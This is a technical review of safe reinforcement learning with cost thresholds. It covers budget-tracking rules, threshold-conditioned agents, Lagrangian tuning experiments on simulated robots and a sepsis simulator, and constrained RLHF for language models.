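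Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) explain in *Beyond Hard Constraints* that exact subtraction can fail when an action's outcome is random. Suppose a robot has a remaining budget of 6 and turns into a street that is equally likely to be empty or crowded. Crossing costs nothing if the street is empty and at least 8 if it is crowded. Turning in is acceptable on average, because the expected cost can be as low as 4. But if the street is crowded, the robot still has a budget of 6 and no action that fits within it.

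Their rule for the new budget is

z ← V(s′) + (z − Q(s, a))/γ

where V(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the new state, and Q(s, a) is the lowest expected cost of taking action a in the old state and then being as careful as possible. Ignoring discounting, the robot has 6 − 4 = 2 units to spare. Its new budget is 0 + 2 = 2 if the street is empty and 8 + 2 = 10 if it is crowded. The average is still 6, and in both cases some action fits. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that an agent which takes only actions within this budget respects the average limit.

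The rule also excludes some policies that would have met the limit, which causes some unnecessary caution. In a small grid world where the true optimum could be computed, the agent matched it when movements were certain and earned slightly less when they were random.

A remaining budget can also set a limit for the next step. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides it by the number of steps left:

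limit for this step = remaining budget / remaining steps

With a budget of 20 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 20/100 = 0.2 per step. If the agent has used 15 after 50 steps, the limit falls to 5/50 = 0.1. A separate program replaces any action whose cost would exceed the limit, and it tightens the limit further in dense or changing traffic. In four simulated driving tasks, this method reduced the average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent. The comparison agent had no safety limit, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from tracking the budget.

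The division works best for costs that vary in degree, such as closeness to another car. If each unsafe step costs exactly 1, an agent with a budget of 25 for 1,000 steps starts with a limit of 0.025, so it may not take any unsafe step. The limit rises while the budget goes unused, reaching 1 by the last 25 steps. Without the adjustment for traffic, the agent could then be unsafe on almost every step until the episode ends.

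### One agent for many thresholds

An operator may want a delivery robot to be stricter on a school day than on a Sunday. The simplest way to allow this is to give the agent the threshold as an extra input and train it at several values, but this doesn't work reliably. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained two such agents on data collected at thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, and tested them at every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70. At the ten thresholds with no training data, the agents exceeded the limit by an average of 3.5 to 22.9 units, depending on the task.

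Their own method, constraint-conditioned policy optimisation, learns how the value of each action depends on the threshold. It writes the expected future return and the expected future cost each as a product

Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d)

where ψ is a list of features of the state and action, and z is a list of weights that depends only on the threshold d. If the weights change smoothly with d, the method can estimate them for thresholds between those it has data for. For any chosen d it then calculates the multiplier and the best action probabilities directly, instead of adjusting λ round by round. Finally, it trains the policy network to imitate those probabilities. An "unseen" threshold is therefore one at which no agent collected data, though the network may have practised on calculated answers for it.

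On the same unseen thresholds, this agent exceeded the limit by only 0.3 to 3.3 units on average. It earned less than both simpler agents on two of the five tasks and less than one of them on a third. Four of the ten unseen thresholds (10, 15, 65 and 70) lie outside the range of the data, but the results are averaged over all ten, so it is unclear whether the agent did worse on those four.

Yao and colleagues also blended the outputs of two separately trained agents. For example, the blend for a threshold of 30 gave equal weight to the agents for 20 and 40. On a task where a drone flies along a corridor, one such blend exceeded unseen thresholds by 60 units on average. The theory of the return-cost frontier supports choosing one of the two agents at random before each episode, but not blending their outputs. Averaging two agents' motor commands may produce a command that neither agent would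 use.

The Constrained Decision Transformer of Liu and colleagues learns from a fixed log without solving a constrained problem. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, takes in the recent states and actions along with two targets: the return the agent should still collect and the cost it may still incur. It then predicts the action that appeared in the log under similar targets. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just earned from the first target and the cost just incurred from the second.

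The two targets can conflict. If an operator asks for a return of 80 at a cost of 10, and the best episode in the log with a cost of at most 10 returned only 60, the network has to miss one of them. Liu and colleagues add artificial examples that train the network to copy that best safe episode when a request is impossible. At a threshold of 10, their agent's average cost was within the limit on all five tasks. A plain transformer with a cost target exceeded the limit on all five, and so did their agent when it was trained without the artificial examples.

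Brahmanage and Kumar compared their own agent with this transformer on 38 tasks, averaging the results over three thresholds. On 21 Safety Gym tasks, the transformer's average cost was 1.06 times the threshold, while their agent's was 0.57 times, which is within the threshold but does not follow it closely. The transformer had the higher normalised return on these tasks, 0.54 against 0.38. On nine driving tasks, both agents' costs averaged about 0.8 times the threshold, and their agent had the higher return, 0.69 against 0.42.

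### Budgets and tasks outside the training range

Liu and colleagues also gave their agent cost targets above the highest cost in its log. Its actual cost levelled off, so it stayed safe but did not use the extra allowance. A simpler agent, which imitated the log with the threshold as an added input, did worse in this range. On one task its cost rose sharply, and on others its return fell.

Levelling off is harmless at loose thresholds, but an agent that keeps to the strictest behaviour in its training data will break any stricter threshold. A similar problem may arise during an episode if the agent exceeds its limit. Plain subtraction then makes the remaining budget negative, whereas the cost targets in the transformer's training data are never below zero.

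Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, avoid negative inputs by setting the remaining budget to zero whenever it would be negative. Their agents adapt to a new task with fixed network parameters, using only a record of their earlier episodes, which they receive as an input. The agents learn by imitating a teacher program that explores more when more budget remains.

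One version of the training data started every episode with the largest budget, so low remaining budgets appeared only after the teacher had incurred costs. The other version varied the starting budget. On a grid world with a hidden goal, the varied budgets raised the basic agent's final return by 0.167 and lowered its average cost by about 0.8. On two navigation tasks, they nearly doubled its return but also raised its cost.

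Kwon and colleagues then added a multiplier that changes while the agent is in use. Each deployment starts with λ = 0, and after each episode the program sets

λ ← λ + η(G − B)/B_max

where G is the episode's cost, B is its budget, B_max is the largest budget in training and η is the step size. It keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum. A higher λ reduces the probability of actions with a high predicted cost. For a fixed history, the average predicted cost of the next step falls as λ rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the predicted costs. This doesn't guarantee that the cost of a whole episode will fall, because different actions lead to different situations later.

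In a task where a simulated four-legged robot had to keep below a hidden speed limit, the adjusted agent exceeded its budget in 18 per cent of episodes, compared with 36 per cent for the basic agent. But when it did, it exceeded the budget by about 12 units instead of 6, so the average excess over all episodes was the same, and its return was 18 per cent lower. In a similar task with a two-legged robot, the adjusted agent exceeded its budget in 16 per cent of episodes, compared with 12 per cent for the basic agent.

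All the test budgets in these experiments were within the training range, and only the tasks were new. The Constrained Decision Transformer, which had followed its cost targets well on familiar tasks, almost never found the goal in the grid world. It exceeded its budget by an average of 20 units per episode on one speed-limit task and 40 on the other, compared with 2 to 3 for the basic agent.

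## Experiments that vary the threshold in simulated tasks

Trained agents can fall short of the concave return-cost frontier by amounts that vary with the threshold, so researchers have to measure the effect of changing the threshold.

### Eight tasks at two thresholds

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four of them, a simple robot on a flat surface has to circle a point, reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. In the other four, a simulated body (a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a half-cheetah or a four-legged ant) has to move forward as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit. All agents trained for 35 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

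On each task, they first trained agents with the multiplier λ fixed at 25 values between 0.1 and 10 to trace an approximate return-cost frontier. They then set two thresholds and compared three ways of choosing λ at each: a fixed value read off the frontier, the ordinary running-sum update, and PID control. With ten seeds per configuration, the experiment took 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 training runs.

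The ordinary update gave these averages over the last 5 per cent of training, with the agent's measured cost in brackets:

| Task | Stricter threshold | Return (cost) | Looser threshold | Return (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 42.4 (9.6) | 25 | 41.8 (19.9) |
| Goal | 10 | 6.6 (9.1) | 25 | 22.8 (25.5) |
| Buttons | 10 | 0.5 (7.8) | 25 | 5.6 (26.7) |
| Push | 10 | 0.6 (8.9) | 25 | 4.4 (25.4) |
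| Hopper | 25 | 1,683 (24.5) | 400 | 1,683 (357.8) |
| Walker | 25 | 3,128 (22.6) | 400 | 3,400 (381.7) |
| Half-cheetah | 25 | 2,746 (22.3) | 400 | 2,940 (315.4) |
| Ant | 25 | 3,387 (27.8) | 400 | 2,727 (323.5) |

Tightening the threshold from 25 to 10 cut the return by 71 per cent on the goal task but did not reduce it on the circle task. Both tasks used the same robot, learning algorithm and thresholds, so a designer could not have predicted the effect on each task from the thresholds alone.

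The circle robot apparently needs little of its allowance. With a fixed multiplier intended for a threshold of 25, it ended with a cost of 4.8 and a return of 45.2, close to the highest in the comparison. Spoor and colleagues describe this task's frontier as steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. The separate fixed-multiplier runs suggest that most of the steep part lies below a cost of 5.

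Raising the hopper's threshold from 25 to 400 increased its cost from 25 to 358 but did not change its return. The experiments of Wagner and colleagues showed the same pattern.

### Agents that miss their threshold

Under PID control, the agent with a threshold of 10 broke its limit on the goal task, with a cost of 27.5. This let it keep a return of 22.3, compared with 24.7 at a threshold of 25, which makes the task look far less sensitive to the threshold.

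The agent's multiplier, λ, probably rose too slowly. It started at 1, and in each of the 1,750 training rounds it increased by 0.0001 per unit of excess cost. An excess of 17.5 in every round would have raised λ to about 4.1 by the end, below the fixed multiplier of 4.67 that Spoor and colleagues chose for this threshold. For the threshold of 25, the same rough calculation gives about 2.0, below the fixed multiplier of 2.31, and that agent's cost also stayed too high, at 30.8. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of the controller, so a faster one might have met both limits.

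The threshold also affects which method looks best. The next table shows, for each task, the method with the highest return among those whose average cost was within the limit:

| Task | Best at the stricter threshold | Best at the looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | fixed multiplier | PID |
| Goal | ordinary update | none met the limit |
| Buttons | ordinary update | PID |
| Push | ordinary update | PID |
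| Hopper | ordinary update | PID |
| Walker | ordinary update | ordinary update |
| Half-cheetah | PID | fixed multiplier |
| Ant | PID | ordinary update |

The walker is the only task where the same method wins at both thresholds. Some of the wins are very narrow. On the goal task with a threshold of 25, two of the methods exceeded the limit by about half a unit. On the hopper task with a threshold of 400, PID control earned 1,713 and the ordinary update earned 1,683, with standard deviations of about 150.

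The results from the four navigation tasks are more convincing. At a threshold of 10, the ordinary update met the limit on all four tasks and PID control met it on one. At 25, PID control met the limit on three tasks and the ordinary update met it on one, although the ordinary update exceeded the limit by less than 2 on the other three. An algorithm chosen for its results at 25 may therefore fail to meet a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing algorithms at several thresholds on every task.

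### Equal steps up and down from 25

A designer can test for concavity by moving the threshold equally far in both directions. If the frontier V is concave, then

V(25) − V(15) ≥ V(35) − V(25)

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained a PPO agent with a Lagrange multiplier at safety thresholds of 15, 25 and 35 on eight simulated robot tasks that run on graphics processors. The agent adapted to all three thresholds on every task. Tightening the threshold from 25 to 15 reduced the agent's return substantially more than loosening it to 35 raised the return.

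A concave frontier would produce this result, but there are other possible explanations. One is that a threshold of 25 was already slack on some tasks, so loosening it couldn't help. On the easiest versions of two tasks, even a PPO agent trained without any constraint ended with a cost below 25. In one task, a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling, and in the other, a two-legged robot has to avoid stepping in hazard zones.

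Whether a threshold is slack can depend on the learning algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues also trained agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience. Without a constraint, the SAC agent's cost exceeded the limit of 25 on the humanoid task. With a Lagrange multiplier, it stayed within the limit and earned a reward of 4,988, compared with 2,719 for the PPO agent. The PPO agent's cost seems to have been low partly because it hadn't learned the task very well. A designer who finds that a threshold is slack should check again after switching to a better algorithm.

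On two other tasks, the constrained SAC agent's costs were only 5.4 and 0.4, and it earned a lower return than the PPO agent. It was far more cautious than the threshold of 25 required, so its returns on these tasks are weak evidence of how much return an agent must give up to meet that threshold.

Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that agents train badly at strict thresholds, which would exaggerate the loss from tightening. The results from Safety-Gymnasium give some support to this.

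### Returns that fall faster than they should

Concavity limits how much return a stricter threshold can remove. Suppose that a parked robot has no cost and earns nothing. An operator can then take a robot trained at threshold d and run it in only a share μ of episodes, chosen at random, leaving it parked in the rest. Its average cost and return both fall to μ times what they were, so

V(μd) ≥ μV(d)

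If an operator cuts the average cost by 60 per cent, the best attainable return should fall by no more than 60 per cent.

On three of the four navigation tasks, the ordinary update did worse than this:

| Task | Fall in cost | Fall in return | Return at the stricter threshold | Return from parking the looser agent part of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 64% | 71% | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| Buttons | 71% | 92% | 0.5 | 1.6 |
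| Push | 65% | 87% | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The last column uses the same average cost as the agent trained at a limit of 10. On the push task, for example, the agent trained at 25 would run in 35 per cent of episodes and earn 0.35 × 4.38 = 1.5, more than twice what the agent trained at 10 earns.

The shortfall on the goal task is a little over one standard error, so it could be due to chance. It is about three standard errors on the push task and five on the button task. The assumption about parking is least certain for the button task, where moving obstacles might touch a stationary robot, but the conclusion there would hold even if a parked robot had a cost of 5.

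These agents therefore lost more return than the stricter threshold required. A designer who compared the two trained agents would overestimate how much return is lost by setting the threshold to 10, because part of the loss came from poor training. Parking the robot at random is a crude remedy, because it controls only the average cost.

Training settings can matter more than the threshold. On their own version of the push task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered a setting that limits how much each PPO update can change the policy. With the threshold still at 25, the returns of three constrained algorithms rose from 25–34 to about 81. A designer who measured the threshold's effect with the original setting would have been measuring it on a poorly tuned agent.

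An agent's behaviour also depends on when in training the limit is introduced. On the hardest version of the hazard-zone task, agents that trained under the limit from the start were too cautious and left much of their allowance unused. Agents that first learned the task without a limit and then trained under the same one made better use of their allowance. The same approach failed on a robot-arm task, where most of the algorithms ended above the limit.

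### A curve that steepens twice

The hopper's frontier departs from theory in a different way. Spoor and colleagues found that the hopper's return rises steeply up to a cost of about 25, more slowly up to about 300, and then steeply again. On the hopper and push tasks, they also found short stretches where the return falls as the cost rises. The button task's curve is close to a straight line.

The true frontier can't steepen again after flattening, because an operator could get a higher return at the same average cost by mixing agents from either side of the flat stretch. In the separate runs at the two thresholds, for example, the ordinary-update agent with a threshold of 25 earned 1,683 at a cost of 25, and the fixed-multiplier agent intended for a threshold of 400 earned 1,980 at a cost of 429. Using the second agent in a random 80 per cent of episodes and the first in the rest would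 give a return of about 1,920 at an average cost of 347. The PID agent earned only 1,713 at the same cost. The difference isn't statistically reliable, however, because the return of 1,980 has a standard deviation of 623 between seeds.

Such a curve is also an odd result for a sweep over fixed penalties. With a penalty of λ, the best policy has the highest score R − λC. If a policy's point on the graph lies below the straight line between two others, its score is lower than a weighted average of their scores, so at least one of them beats it. Exact training would therefore never select that policy, whatever the value of λ. Every fixed-penalty optimum lies on the concave hull, the lowest concave curve that no attainable point rises above.

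This rules out an explanation based only on the limits of neural networks. The best returns that single networks can reach may not form a concave curve, but exact fixed-penalty training would skip any dip in that curve and leave a gap in the graph instead of tracing the dip.

Averaging over seeds can't create the dip on its own either. If training found a best policy for the penalty with every seed, the policies would all have the same score, so their points and the average of those points would lie on one straight line along the hull.

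Spoor and colleagues smoothed their curves, and they suggest that smoothing across very variable seeds may explain the stretches where return falls. For this explanation to work, the original points must also be faulty. An equally weighted moving average of a concave curve is itself concave, except perhaps near its ends, because each step of the smoothed curve is parallel to a line joining two points of the original, and the slopes of these lines decrease as the window moves to the right.

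Imperfect training must therefore be part of the explanation, and averaging and smoothing may change the shape of the resulting errors. For example, the hopper may learn a slow gait at most penalties and a faster one only when the penalty is very weak. This is a guess, but such a change in gait would produce a second steep section.

The penalties in this sweep weren't strictly fixed either. Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient as Stooke and colleagues had done, so the effective penalty per unit of cost was λ times a factor that changed throughout training. With exact gradients, an agent could then settle on a compromise between return and cost only at λ = 1. But the sweep produced a wide range of compromises, probably because the estimated gradients are noisy and training stops after a set number of steps. The concave hull argument therefore doesn't strictly apply to these agents,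 although the true frontier must still be concave.

A smaller experiment confirms that such curves depend partly on the learning algorithm. Spoor and colleagues repeated the sweep on the circle task with SAC, using 15 multipliers and five seeds. The curve had a different shape from PPO's, and PPO achieved the better trade-off. The true frontier depends only on the task, so at least one curve must fall short of it.

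### When loosening lowers performance

A looser threshold sometimes reduces the return that agents achieve, even though it can't reduce the best attainable return. When the ant's threshold rose from 25 to 400, its average return fell from 3,387 to 2,727 with the ordinary update and from 3,332 to 2,204 with PID control. Standard deviations between seeds rose from 23 to 1,055 and from 73 to 4,392, respectively. Some agents with the looser threshold evidently did very badly, which pulled down the average.

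Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPiano*, found a similar reversal in a very different task, where four simulated robot hands play *The Great Gate of Kiev* on a piano. The cost measures how far the hands' total motor power exceeds a set level. They tried limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144 on the total cost of an episode. Over the piece's 720 steps, these limits allow an average excess of 0.006, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.2 per step. They trained two algorithms, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and conservative update policy (CUP), with three seeds at each limit.

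With CPO, the hands earned less reward and played less accurately at the two stricter limits than at the two looser ones. With CUP, they played least accurately at the loosest limit. When the limit was 4.32, both algorithms ended with average costs above it, so the experiment doesn't show how well the hands could play within that limit.

The CUP result doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, because the agents weren't trained to maximise accuracy directly. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of pressed keys that were correct with the share of required keys that the hands pressed. The reward also includes other things, such as moving the fingertips close to the right keys. In a separate experiment, noise in the hands' observations lowered the F1 score from about 0.29 to 0.15 while the reward hardly changed. Designers can't assume that loosening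 the threshold will improve a measure other than the reward.

Chance is another possible explanation, since three seeds are few. Tomilin and colleagues measured how precisely an agent's final reward and cost can be estimated from different numbers of seeds. Averaged over their tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 40 per cent either side of the mean with three seeds and 22 per cent with five. With ten seeds, it extended about 5 per cent either side on the easiest tasks and 30 per cent on the hardest. On two tasks, the results from three seeds happened to be close together and gave a narrower interval than 20 seeds did.

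A comparison between two thresholds is less precise still, because both results are uncertain. If each result has an interval of 30 per cent of its mean and the two means are similar, the interval for their difference is about 42 per cent of the mean. Even with ten seeds, an experiment on a hard task could easily miss a threshold effect of 20 or 25 per cent.

### Simulated cost and real harm

In these experiments, a unit of cost can represent different things. In one CRAX task, the cost rises when a leg that should stay in the air touches the floor, and in another it rises when a robot runs too fast. Both tasks use a threshold of 25, but there is no reason to think it represents the same amount of harm in each.

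In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of sepsis treatment from the hospital records of one intensive-care patient. The agent sets the patient's oxygen, fluids and blood-pressure drugs, and can change them only a limited number of times in 96 hours. The safety limit is a blood lactate level of 8.5 millimoles per litre. Lactate rises when tissues don't get enough oxygen.

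Wang and colleagues trained agents with lactate limits much stricter than the real limit of 8.5, as a safety margin. The training limits ranged from 2.8 for agents with 5 treatment decisions to 3.5 for agents with 20. With eight decisions the limit was 2.9, and a CPO agent that chose when to make them kept lactate below 8.5 in all 500 test episodes, counting from the twentieth hour. Lactate averaged 6.2, well above the training limit. The tests had 20 times as much random variation as the training, which may explain some of the gap.

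The timing of an agent's decisions greatly affected how often it stayed below 8.5. A CPO agent that made its eight decisions at equal intervals did so in only 0.6 per cent of test episodes. The threshold alone would give a poor idea of how either agent behaved.

The effect of the training limit is hard to isolate in these results because the limit and the number of decisions changed together. Wang and colleagues also varied the limit while holding the number of decisions at ten, and describe those figures as a sensitivity check. But they trained only one policy for each method and setting. The standard deviations they report come from testing the same policy repeatedly, so they don't measure how much the results would change if training were repeated.

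The larger problem is that the 8.5 limit on lactate is far above the levels that Wang and colleagues acknowledge are dangerous. Doctors consider lactate above 2 abnormal, and patients with levels above 4 are significantly more likely to die. An agent with a perfect safety score and an average lactate of 6.2 is therefore keeping its simulated patient in a dangerous state. Wang and colleagues call for further work on how the policy would change at clinically validated limits. More simulations might show this for this one patient, but the simulator doesn't model death, so it can't show how many lives a lower limit would save.

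Many real harms have no agreed measure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) gives the example of driving that feels uncomfortable or risky to passengers. One option is to learn the cost from people, who compare pairs of episodes and mark each one as safe or unsafe. The usual statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, fits costs that reproduce those judgements. Li and colleagues point out that these costs can rank every episode correctly and still have the wrong average.

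If nine episodes in ten have a true cost of 10 and the other has a cost of 200, the average is 29, which is above a threshold of 25. A learned model might give the bad episode a cost of 60. It would still rank the episodes in the same order and put the same ones above 25, but the average would be 15, and the agent would seem to have plenty of room to take more risks. Such errors are plausible because accidents tend to cascade. A robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to be in danger over the next few steps, so a few episodes have very high costs.

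Li and colleagues propose training the model to place unsafe episodes at least a distance δ above the threshold, instead of just above it. They prove that this raises the estimated costs of those episodes. Choosing δ is much like choosing a safety margin, because too large a value would make the average estimate too high and the agent too cautious.

A learned cost also has no natural unit. Li and colleagues set the threshold to zero on the learned scale, which represents what the people who labelled the episodes considered the limit of safety. A designer could raise or lower the threshold, but would have to consult the labellers again to find out what the change meant.

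## Experiments on language models trained under a harm limit

A chatbot's decision problem looks simpler than a walking robot's, because researchers can treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action. But they have to learn a measure of harm from human judgements, since no simulator can count harmful sentences the way one can count a robot's collisions.

### A score for helpfulness and a score for harm

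Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to fine-tune a chatbot. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to raise its average score. Because there is only one score, the people comparing answers have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful but a refusal is safer.

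Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgements. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and an answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The chatbot's problem is then

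maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r and c are the two learned scores. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. They settled for a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee a limit on every answer.

The safety labels determine where zero lies on the cost scale, because training pushes the costs of answers labelled unsafe above zero and those of answers labelled safe below it. Under the cost model, an answer with cost c has an estimated probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ) of being unsafe, so a cost of 0 corresponds to 50 per cent and a cost of −3 to about 5 per cent.

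### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, and ran the whole procedure three times, setting the threshold to 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Crowdworkers judged 53 per cent of the original chatbot's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final one's. They also found the final chatbot more helpful, by an Elo margin that corresponds to winning about 89 per cent of comparisons.

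Dai and colleagues never trained two chatbots that differed only in the threshold, so these results can't show what tightening it from 0 to −3 did. Between the first two rounds, they also added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, retrained both scoring models, and made the multiplier's step size four times as large.

One experiment trained chatbots with a fixed penalty on harm, using seven values from 0.01 to 100. Penalties of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the chatbot trained with an adjustable multiplier still did better on both.

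### Why a reference model smooths the response

Training on learned scores alone can pull a chatbot far from ordinary language. Designers therefore add a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is usually the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the average of ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a fixed multiplier λ and a given prompt, the best policy maximises

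Σ π(y | x) [r − λc − β ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]

with the sum running over all possible answers. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing. This requires r − λc − β ln(π/π_ref) to be the same for every answer, and therefore

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp((r − λc)/β)

With the reference penalty, a small change in λ changes each answer's probability only slightly, whereas without it a small change can switch the chatbot entirely from one answer to another, as happens with the three-route robot.

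Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a risky one with r = 1 and c = 1 and a safe one with r = 0 and c = 0. The reference model gives them equal odds, and β is 0.5. The probability of the risky answer is then

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(1 − λ)/β))

With no limit, λ is 0 and p is 0.88. The average cost equals p, so any threshold below 0.88 is binding, and it requires a multiplier of λ = 1 + β ln((1 − d)/d). The table gives this multiplier for three values of β:

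| Threshold d | λ when β = 0.1 | λ when β = 0.5 | λ when β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 1.69 | 3.77 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 2.10 | 5.39 |
| 0.01 | 1.46 | 3.30 | 10.19 |

If β, the weight of the reference penalty, were zero, λ would be 1 at all four thresholds. A larger β moves the four values of λ further apart, so an error in λ changes p less. Raising λ from 1 to 1.1 lowers p from 0.50 to 0.45 when β is 0.5, to 0.27 when β is 0.1, and to zero when β is zero.

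The same penalty smooths the corner in the three-route robot's behaviour at d = 10. Suppose its reference policy takes the careful, ordinary and fast routes equally often, and β is 1:

| Threshold d | Careful | Ordinary | Fast | λ | λ with no reference penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10.6% | 89.1% | 0.3% | 0.39 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 4.2% | 93.7% | 2.1% | 0.29 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| 11 | 2.4% | 91.4% | 6.2% | 0.23 | 0.1 |

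The agent already uses the fast route occasionally at a threshold of 9, so a designer could discover it before loosening the limit. The multiplier also has a single value at each threshold and changes gradually.

The multiplier λ measures more than lost helpfulness, because loosening the harm limit also lets the chatbot stay closer to the reference model, which reduces the penalty for departing from it. In the two-answer case, loosening the limit from 0.1 to 0.2 raises average helpfulness by 0.1, or one unit per unit of harm, but the multiplier at 0.1 is 2.10. A designer who took λ as the helpfulness lost per unit of harm avoided would overestimate that loss by a factor of about two.

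When training also penalises departure from a reference model, a fixed penalty on harm can in principle produce the same policy as any binding harm threshold, provided some policy is safer than the threshold requires. The poor results Dai and colleagues got with penalties of 1 and 2 are therefore probably due to how training proceeded, or to the gaps between the penalties they tried, rather than to a general weakness of fixed penalties.

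### Calculating the multiplier before training

The formula for the best policy also lets a designer find λ without training the chatbot. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, showed that the right multiplier is the non-negative λ that minimises

D(λ) = β × average over prompts of ln E[exp((r − λ(c − d))/β)]

The expectation E is over the reference model's answers. A designer can therefore sample answers from the reference model once, score them, and calculate λ for any number of thresholds. The chatbot then needs only one training run, with r − λc as its reward.

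D is smooth and convex, so an ordinary optimisation method finds its minimum quickly. Its curvature equals the variance of the costs divided by β, which is also the rate at which the average cost falls as λ rises. If all the answers to a prompt have nearly the same cost, even a large increase in λ will barely lower the average.

Huang and colleagues set the threshold as a margin, the amount by which the trained chatbot must be safer than the reference model. In the two-answer case, the reference model's average cost is 0.5, so a margin of 0.3 is the same as a threshold of 0.2. They calculated λ for different margins using 1,000 prompts, 128 answers per prompt from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, and the cost model from Dai and colleagues. They report that their calculations effectively predicted how much safer the trained models became.

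This calculation is the most direct way yet to estimate a threshold's effect before training. It is less reliable for behaviour that the reference model rarely shows. An answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand attempts will usually be missing from a sample of 128, even if training under a strict limit would make it common. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the best policy and that the scores are correct.

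### When a higher score stops being better

Limits can also protect against errors in the scores. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the model's reply matched a human's wording, and the other measured whether it had the same intent as the human's, such as asking a question. Neither measured harm. In place of human judgement, the researchers used a separate evaluation that averaged several measures of text quality and diversity.

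As training raised either score, the evaluation improved at first and then got worse. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point a proxy point. They used several training runs to find it, then set it as the threshold. In their best method, the model had to hit the threshold on both scores while staying as close as possible to the original GPT-2.

They then moved the thresholds 10 per cent down and 10 per cent up, with five seeds for each setting. Both changes made the final evaluation results worse. With the lower thresholds, the model improved faster early in training but levelled off sooner. With the higher thresholds, its scores kept rising after they had stopped tracking quality. As with the piano-playing hands, the evaluation measured something other than the return that the model was trained to maximise.

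The best thresholds also depended on each other, and those found by considering both scores together worked better than those found separately. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, a 2025 paper, reused the method with a learned reward model, repeated the search several times, and kept the most conservative threshold.

### Limits on how often a rule is broken

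Few experiments on language models seem to change only the threshold and report helpfulness and harm at each value. Newer work has concentrated on other problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method of Dai and colleagues doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a limit that holds with high confidence. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost as the model generates text.

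*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) makes the threshold easier to interpret by recording only whether each attempt breaks a rule. A threshold of 0.01 then allows 1 per cent of attempts to break a rule. The paper adds such limits to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for fine-tuning language models. GRPO samples several attempts at the same task and rates each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average.

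The order in which the algorithm combines and standardises reward and cost can determine whether the threshold has any effect. Suppose the multiplier λ is 0.02, none of the attempts in a group earns a reward, and some of them break the rule. If the algorithm combines reward and cost before standardising, the combined scores differ only because of the cost. Dividing by their standard deviation cancels the 0.02, so the cost has as much influence as if λ were 1. If the algorithm standardises reward and cost separately and then combines them, the multiplier stays at 0.02.

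Girgis and colleagues compared the two versions in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery charged. The limit on lava was 1 per cent in both experiments, and the limit on low battery was 1 per cent in one and 10 per cent in the other. When the algorithm combined the scores before standardising them, both violation rates fell to nearly zero in each experiment, and the agent performed worse at its task. When it standardised them separately, both rates settled near their limits. A designer who had tested only the first version might have concluded that the agent didn't respond to the threshold.

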